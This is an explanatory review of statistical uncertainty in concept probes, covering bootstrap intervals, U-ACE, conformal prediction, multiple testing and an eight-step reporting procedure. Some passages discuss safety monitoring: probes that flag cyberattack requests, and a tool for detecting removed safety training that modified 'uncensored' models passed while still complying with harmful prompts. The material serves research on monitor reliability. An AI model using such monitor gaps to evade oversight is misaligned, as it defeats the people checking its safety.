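U-ACE was tested on a ResNet-18 scene classifier with 730 concepts, and its rankings were compared with those from human concept labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference for the 20 most important concepts was 0.09 with ADE20k pictures and 0.11 with Pascal pictures, compared with 0.13 and 0.41 for TCAV. Switching between the two picture collections moved a concept's rank by an average of 0.19 with U-ACE and 0.41 with TCAV.

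U-ACE and two other methods that use CLIP searched 2,020 words for known spurious features, such as snow for dogsleds, in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. U-ACE placed one among its top 50 concepts for 36 of 40 classes, compared with 29 and 31 for the other two. On a dataset of bird pictures, however, TCAV came closer than U-ACE to the rankings from human labels. On average, TCAV's top 20 concepts shared 5.2 with the top 20 from those labels, compared with 4.5 for U-ACE.

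The prior seems to account for much of the benefit. With a standard Bayesian regression that used a different prior, the difference from the human-label rankings rose from 0.09 to 0.39 on ADE20k and from 0.11 to 0.40 on Pascal. Calculating a distribution improves an explanation only if the prior reflects the noise in each concept.

Piratla and colleagues also argue that repeated refitting measures uncertainty poorly. They compared three uncertainty estimates for 215 concepts with the error rates of classifiers for the same concepts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, U-ACE's estimate scored 0.36 and the variance over 100 refits scored −0.13. But a high error rate means that the layer doesn't encode a concept well enough for a linear classifier to detect it reliably. With enough data, the direction for such a concept can still be very stable across samples. The comparison therefore shows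 that refitting is a poor measure of how well the layer encodes a concept, but it doesn't test how well refitting measures a direction's precision.

#### Newer probabilistic methods

Since 2025, researchers have modelled the direction or the sensitivity itself. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) takes the difference between the activations in each pair of prompts, applies a linear transformation and scales the result to length 1. It assumes that these unit vectors scatter symmetrically around the concept direction, following the von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a normal distribution on a sphere. The most likely concept direction is then the direction of their sum. Scaling prevents a few pairs with very long differences from dominating the estimate. The method returns a single direction, and computing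 an interval would need a further step, such as resampling the pairs.

For TCAV, the α† score of Schnoor and colleagues is the most direct successor to the Bayesian methods. It depends less on a chosen prior than a Gaussian process probe does.

### When the probe is the best of many seeds

Training a non-linear probe with different random seeds can give different solutions, so researchers often train several probes and keep the best. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) trained each type of probe with 100 seeds to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then kept the seed with the lowest validation loss and reported its test loss.

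Compared with a typical seed, this lowered the test loss by 0.008 on average (median 0.003). For the simplest linear probe, the loss fell only from 0.064 to 0.062. Changing the type of probe made a much larger difference, since the best type had a typical loss of 0.025.

To find out how much the reported loss would vary with another 100 seeds, the researchers couldn't use an ordinary bootstrap. A resample of 100 seeds includes the best one 63% of the time, and then returns exactly the same test loss. The three best seeds account for 95% of all resamples, so the interval depends on only a few values. Kramár and colleagues use a smoothed version instead:

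1. Record each seed's validation loss and test loss.
2. Fit a smooth two-dimensional distribution to these pairs, with the test loss on a logit scale so that it stays between 0 and 1.
3. Draw 100 artificial seeds from this distribution, choose the one with the lowest validation loss and record its test loss.
4. Repeat 20,000 times and report the middle 95% of the results.

Smoothing itself increases the standard deviation of both losses by about 10% with 100 seeds and the researchers' rule for setting the amount of smoothing.

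The interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of seed. It keeps the training, validation and test data fixed, so even a tiny test set would not widen it. For language models used as classifiers, Kramár and colleagues calculate a different interval, which covers only the uncertainty from the finite test set. They say that the two intervals measure different things, although both appear in the same chart. To compare a probe with a language model, a researcher would need to resample the test prompts for both and the seeds for the probe.

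### Uncertainty about one input's label

A precise direction can still leave an input's label uncertain, and an imprecise direction can predict most labels correctly. *Conformal prediction* deals only with the label. It replaces a single prediction with a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. A simple version works as follows:

1. Fit the probe and set aside n labelled examples that played no part in training.
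2. For each of these, calculate how badly the probe's output fits the correct label, for instance 1 minus the probability it gives to that label.
3. Sort the n results and take the one at position 0.95(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new input, include every label whose result is no higher than the threshold.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad add conformal prediction to sAwMIL, their probe that classifies statements as true, false or neither, because the raw outputs of an SVM are distances from a boundary, not probabilities. Conformal prediction gives each statement a set of labels. A single label is a confident prediction, and several labels indicate uncertainty. An empty set means that the statement is too unusual to fit any label.

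The guarantee holds only if new inputs come from the same source as the examples set aside, and only on average. For example, a probe could be right for 99% of statements about cities and 91% of statements about medicine and still reach 95% overall if the two are equally common.

The guarantee does not apply to the direction. Even a random direction would satisfy it, though most of the resulting sets would contain several labels. In the 1,000-dimensional example, two researchers with directions 67 degrees apart could each produce valid 95% sets, about 98% of which would contain a single label.

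### What each method covers

| Method | What it covers | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample formula | Sampling of concept and reference examples, for one sensitivity with the difference in means | Trained classifiers; the TCAV score as a whole | One dot product per example |
| Bootstrap, by group where needed | Sampling of examples for any probe, and any choice repeated in each round | New sources of data; its cosines are too high without a correction | About 1,000 refits |
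| Split halves | Agreement between independent samples, for any probe | New sources of data; unreliable if the target changes with sample size | Two fits per split |
| Gaussian process probe | Lack of examples and fuzziness of the concept, for each input | Error in the chosen prior and example weight | Inverting two matrices with one row per example |
| U-ACE | Noise in concept strengths and in their estimated importance | Gaps in CLIP's knowledge of a concept | CLIP scores for all pictures, plus a regression |
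| Smoothed bootstrap of seeds | Choosing the best of many seeds | Sampling of training, validation and test data | Training about 100 probes |
| Conformal prediction | The label of one new input | The direction; inputs from a different source | A set of labelled examples kept out of training |

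## What should a report based on a concept probe state?

In one recent study, intervals changed the interpretation of the probe's scores. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes a tool that checks whether someone has removed a language model's safety training. For each of three concepts, such as harmful content, the tool uses 16 pairs of prompts. One pair asks how to build an explosive device and how to build a birdhouse. At each of the middle layers, the tool computes the difference in means and measures how many within-group standard deviations separate the two groups' average scores. It keeps the layer with the largest separation. A model passes if that separation is above 3.5, and a value below 2 counts as critical.

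Messenger tested 14 models and bootstrapped the pairs to get 95% intervals. For 26 of the 42 combinations of model and concept, the interval included the passing threshold of 3.5, so the data don't show whether the model passed on that concept. Six of the seven models with ordinary instruction training passed on harmful content by their point estimates, but only two would have passed by the lower ends of their intervals.

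The point estimates also tended to be high. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 8.37 on harmful content, above its interval of 3.64 to 7.95. Messenger attributes this to fitting the direction to the same pairs that the tool scores.

### Selection bias and held-out data

*Selection bias* arises when a researcher uses the same data to choose something and to measure how good it is. The bias can be very large when the data have many dimensions. If the earlier 1,000-dimensional example had 16 examples per group and no true difference between the groups, sampling error alone would give the difference in means a length of about √(2 × 1,000/16), or 11.2. Along that direction, the training groups would appear about 11 standard deviations apart, while new examples would show no separation. With a true difference of length 5, the separation would be about 12.2 standard deviations on the training examples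 and 2.0 on new ones.

The inflation is usually smaller in real activations, because most of their variance lies in a few directions. Two models without safety training scored only 0.5 and 0.7 on harmful content.

Using the same pairs to choose the layer adds to the bias, because the layer with the highest score is often one whose error happens to be positive. If 12 layers were equally good and had independent errors, the highest score would be too high by 1.6 standard errors on average. Errors in neighbouring layers are similar, so the real figure is lower. Messenger also used the same 14 models to set the pass and critical thresholds. When the thresholds were recalculated without each model in turn, the tool classified 10 of the 14 as their labels implied.

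Messenger recommends reporting the lower end of the interval. This is more cautious, but it doesn't remove the bias, because every resample consists of pairs that helped to choose the direction. To remove the bias, the researcher can choose the layer and fit the direction on some pairs, then measure the separation on others. When pairs are scarce, the researcher can use cross-validation, for example by holding out 4 of the 16 pairs at a time and repeating the choice and the fit on the other 12. Messenger suggests cross-validation as an improvement for later versions.

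A held-out score measures how well the *estimated* direction separates the groups. In the 1,000-dimensional example, that separation is 2.0, while the true direction would give 5. A low score can therefore come from having too few pairs rather than from the model representing the concept weakly.

### Four kinds of failure

The tool's other problem, which held-out data wouldn't have fixed, is that the separation shows that a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, but not whether it refuses them. One model, modified to be "uncensored", passed with a separation of 5.45 and still complied with 97% of harmful test prompts. Another passed with 4.54 and complied with all of them. Across the 14 models, a larger separation was only loosely associated with less compliance (a correlation of −0.55).

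*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim, and lists it with three other kinds of failure. The table shows how all four apply to probes.

| Failure | In a probe | What a report can show |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | New examples, another seed or other settings would change the result | Sample sizes, an interval and the number of tests |
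| Misspecification | Even the best single direction represents the concept poorly | Held-out accuracy of the linear probe next to that of a more flexible one |
| Non-identifiability | Different directions fit equally well but support different conclusions | Results for a second method, and the explanations that remain possible |
| Mismatch between measure and claim | Accuracy serves as evidence that the network uses the concept | The claim next to the measured quantity, with a null test or an intervention |

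According to the paper, ordinary statistical practice deals with estimation error and null tests deal with much of the mismatch, but non-identifiability is the deeper problem because better uncertainty estimates don't solve it. When many directions separate the training groups perfectly, a ridge penalty selects one, but the data don't rule out the others. An interval around the selected direction can be narrow without reflecting these alternatives.

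The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit equally well instead of picking one. A researcher can't list every direction, but can check whether the conclusion holds under another method. If the difference in means and a logistic probe both give a clearly positive sensitivity, the choice between them matters less. If they disagree, the report should give a reason for preferring one. Running fewer tests on the network can't reduce the number of explanations that fit, and may increase it.

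### A procedure in eight steps

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks authors to specify what they are explaining, what kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure error. They should then report the error that remains, the rival explanations, the uncertainty, the comparisons with null models and the scope of the claim. For a concept probe, this becomes:

1. State the claim and the job. "The network encodes stripes" is a claim about detection or description, while "the zebra score depends on stripes" is a claim about what the network does, and it needs a different measurement.
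2. Choose a method that fits the job. The evidence favours logistic regression with a tuned penalty for detection, and the difference in means for describing a concept or steering with it.
3. Fix the layer, the penalty and any threshold on separate data.
4. Report the number of concept examples, reference examples and independent groups, such as speakers, patients or prompt templates.
5. Give an interval for the quantity in the claim, and name what varies in it. An interval for accuracy doesn't support a claim about sensitivity.
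6. Compare a second method with a different target quantity, and give the cosine between the two directions.
7. Run a null test that matches the claim. Shuffled labels test whether the probe found anything, and a randomised network tests whether training mattered.
8. State the scope: the model, the layer, the source of the data and the alternatives that remain open.

Kramár and colleagues give a good example of the third step. No prompt appears in more than one of their training, validation and test sets. They set thresholds on the validation data, and their test data include long documents and attempts to bypass safeguards, neither of which appears in training or validation. A good test score therefore can't come from fitting the threshold to the test inputs.

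The fourth step matters because the choice of groups can reverse a conclusion. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* predicts a probe's accuracy at each layer from the structure of the internal features that feed into its score. For Llama-3.2-1B, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.81 on unseen combinations of concept and layer, where the same concepts appeared in training at other layers. When the test used a concept absent from training, the correlation ranged from −0.74 to 0.48.

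Nicolson and colleagues add two checks on what a direction represents. The first is whether the cosines between related concepts make sense, which they didn't for regular and irregular vascular structures. The second applies to image networks whose activations keep a grid of positions. The probe has a group of weights for each position, and the length of each group, the *spatial norm*, shows how strongly the score depends on that part of the picture. In their melanoma network, the norms for medical concepts were largest in the centre, where the lesion is. The norms for dark corners were large in the corners at the earlier layers. The norms for dark borders were large mainly at the top, which suggested that the example pictures were unbalanced. Training on flipped pictures hardly changed this pattern.

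Their result for rulers shows why it helps to test several layers. The ruler direction seemed to raise the melanoma score at one layer and lower it at a later one. The probes' accuracies differed by less than one percentage point, too little to justify trusting either layer more, and the researchers drew no conclusion. If they had tested only the earlier layer, they could have reported that rulers raise the network's melanoma score.

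These omissions are common. Nicolson and colleagues reviewed published work that uses concept directions and named nine papers that could have benefited from checking related concepts, eight from checking position and six from checking several layers.

### One direction for tracing, another for accuracy

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* uses different training methods for different purposes. To trace which internal features of a language model produce a probe's score for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning or truthfulness, it uses the difference in means, on the grounds that this direction has more causal influence on outputs than the one from logistic regression. To measure accuracy, it uses a second direction, from LDA on the 200 main directions of variation. The paper reports this choice, the 5,000 examples per class, and the split of 80% for training and 20% for validation.

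The disclosure matters because the reported accuracies, 80% to 90% in Gemma-2-2B at the chosen layers, are for the LDA direction, but the paper traces the features of the difference-in-means direction. To relate the two, a reader also needs the accuracy of the difference-in-means direction and the cosine between them. If the cosine were 0.3, for example, the traced features could explain a direction quite unlike the one that achieved 90%.

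Giving the reasons for a choice also lets readers check them. The paper says it needed the LDA correction because activations have many more entries than there are training examples, but these activations have 2,304 entries and the training set has 8,000 examples.

A second argument in the paper is circular. The researchers make the four concept directions perpendicular by subtracting their overlap, then cite the largest remaining cosine, 0.069, as evidence that the model keeps the concepts perpendicular. Subtracting the overlap produces small cosines in any model, so the relevant evidence would be the cosines before the subtraction.

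### Testing many concepts and layers

Testing 20 concepts at 5 layers takes 100 tests. If none of the concepts has a real effect, about five of the tests will still have a p-value below 0.05. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this with a BERT model that has random weights and so has learned nothing. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the model and correlated the main directions of variation at each layer with the reviews' sentiment. Some correlations had p-values below 0.05. The researchers deliberately didn't correct for multiple tests, and they don't expect these correlations to remain significant after a correction.

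With 100 tests, a Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0005, so a null test would need at least 1,999 randomised networks.

The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict. It limits the expected share of false results among the reported results, here to 5%. The researcher sorts the m p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most 0.05k/m, and reports the results with the k smallest p-values. With 100 tests, the five smallest p-values qualify if the fifth is at most 0.0025. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence.

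A third method suits probes well because each randomised network yields results for every concept and layer. The researcher records only the largest result from each randomised network and compares every real result with these maxima. With 99 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, regardless of the number of tests. Neighbouring layers tend to give similar results, which this method accounts for and Bonferroni does not. The results must be on a common scale, or the noisiest layer will supply most of the maxima.

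Intervals also need to be corrected for multiple comparisons. Of 42 separate 95% intervals, about two will on average miss the value they estimate, even if the method is sound. Widening each to 99.9% keeps the chance of any miss at about 5%.

A correction for multiple testing works only if it counts every test, including those for concepts and layers that the researcher abandoned. It also doesn't fix a faulty test. Nicolson and colleagues fit 30 directions per concept and require a p-value below 0.01 to reduce false discoveries. But all 30 directions use the same concept pictures, so their test shares the weakness of the original TCAV test. Choosing one layer in advance, on separate data, avoids much of the multiple-testing problem.

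### An invented example

The report below is invented, including every number in it. It concerns an imaginary network that scores photographs of skin for melanoma.

| Item | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Claim and job | A ruler in the photograph raises the melanoma score. The job is to test what the network does with the concept. |
| Method | Difference in means, from pairs of the same photograph with and without an inserted ruler |
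| Settings | Layer 3 of 5, chosen on 40 pairs from 20 other patients |
| Sample | 200 pairs from 50 patients, and 300 melanoma photographs from 150 further patients for the sensitivities |
| Main result | A step equal to the difference in means raises the log-odds of melanoma by 0.42 on average (interval 0.24 to 0.60, resampling patients). |
| Precision of the direction | Cosine of 0.68 between halves split by patient, which implies about 0.90 with the true direction |
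| Second method | Logistic regression with a tuned penalty: cosine of 0.58 with the first direction. A step of the same length raises the log-odds by 0.15 (−0.02 to 0.32). |
| Other layers | 0.33 at layer 2 and 0.39 at layer 4 |
| Null test | Swapping "with" and "without" for randomly chosen patients, 999 times, never gave as large an effect (p = 0.001). |
| Control | Inserting a plain grey strip instead of a ruler: 0.05 (−0.07 to 0.17) |
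| Direct check | Inserting rulers into 100 new photographs raised the log-odds by 0.36 (0.20 to 0.52). |
| Number of tests | Four objects, so the threshold for p is 0.0125 and every interval is a 98.75% interval |
| Scope | This network, photographs from two hospitals and inserted rulers. Real rulers may come with other differences, such as closer framing. |

The second method's interval includes zero, but this doesn't refute the claim, because logistic regression estimates a filter, which can give the wrong sensitivity even with unlimited data. The report should still include this result because it shows that the conclusion depends on the choice of method. The grey strip result makes it unlikely that inserting just any object would have had the same effect.

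The direct check is the strongest evidence in the table that rulers affect the score, and it doesn't require a probe. Whenever researchers can insert a concept into real inputs, they should do so and compare the outputs. The probe adds information about where in the network the concept has its effect. For concepts that nobody can insert cleanly, such as sarcasm, the conclusion depends more on the probe, so the null test and second method matter more.

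### Is this too much for exploratory work?

Researchers often fit hundreds of probes just to see what looks promising, and completing eight steps for each one would slow them down. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this objection and exempts work meant to generate hypotheses.

For simple methods, computing time is a weak reason to omit a bootstrap or a test with shuffled labels. Both reuse stored activations, so the network doesn't have to run again. At the speed measured for ResNet-50, a thousand refits of the difference in means take about 16 seconds. Computing time is a stronger reason for trained classifiers, since a thousand logistic fits would take over two hours per concept at the measured speed, and RAPTOR would take far longer. For these methods, a few dozen split-half fits are a reasonable substitute.

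Collecting data usually takes more work than computing. Someone can write sixteen more pairs of prompts in an afternoon, but medical images need expert labels, and a second group of speakers has to be recruited. Researchers who can't collect new data can still split their existing examples before they start, explore with one half, and test the most promising results on the other. If the halves would be too small, the report should still label the finding as exploratory.

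The exemption ends when someone acts on the result. Messenger treats scores from a single run as exploratory and advises against using them alone to block a model. But the tool also returns codes for "pass", "review" and "block" so other software can act on a score automatically. A score used this way needs held-out data, an interval and a test of how the model behaves.

Even in exploratory work, researchers should report how many examples they used and how many concepts, layers and methods they tried. Recording this takes a few minutes, and without it nobody can tell whether the best result is better than chance would produce.
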